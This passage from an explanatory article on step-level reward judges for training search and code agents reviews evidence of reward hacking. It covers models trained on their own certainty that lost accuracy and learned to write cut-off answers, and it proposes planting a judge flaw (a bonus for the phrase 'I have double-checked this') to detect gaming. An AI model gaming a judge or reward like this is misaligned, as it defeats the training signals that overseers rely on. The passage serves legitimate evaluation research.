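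*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied code training that rewarded models for their own certainty instead of for passing tests. With one such reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell to 9.3% by training step 200, while training on real test results had reached 15.4% by step 100. The models trained on certainty also learned to write cut-off answers. Certainty is a cruder reward than a good judge's step scores, so this result doesn't mean every judge would fail the same way. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns more generally that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence.

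In its 2025 report on the open-weight reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and warned that a learned judge leads to reward hacking. Xu's and Fan's groups both cite this report as a reason for tying step scores to results. DeepSeek first published it before any of the search-agent methods described here, so it doesn't assess them.

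### Planting a flaw in the judge

Researchers could measure gaming directly by planting a known flaw. For example, they could add 0.2 to a judge's score whenever a step contains the words "I have double-checked this". They would train copies of the same agent with PPR, CriticSearch, Fan's condition, simple addition and results alone, and count how often the words appear as training continues. SSPO has no judge, so they would instead plant false evidence and see whether the agent's searches followed it.

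The agents would need far more than two or three turns, since padding takes many steps. Experts would grade a sample of steps from each run without knowing which method had produced it. If the judge's scores kept rising while the experts' grades did not, the agent would be gaming the judge in ways nobody had planted.

The most important part of the experiment would be to hide the official answers to half the training questions from the training program, while the researchers kept them to measure accuracy. On that half, step scores would have to work without an official answer, as they would for a legal opinion or a research plan. A method that resisted the planted flaw only on questions with visible answers would still be useful for code and factual search, but not for the work that first made people want step-level supervision.
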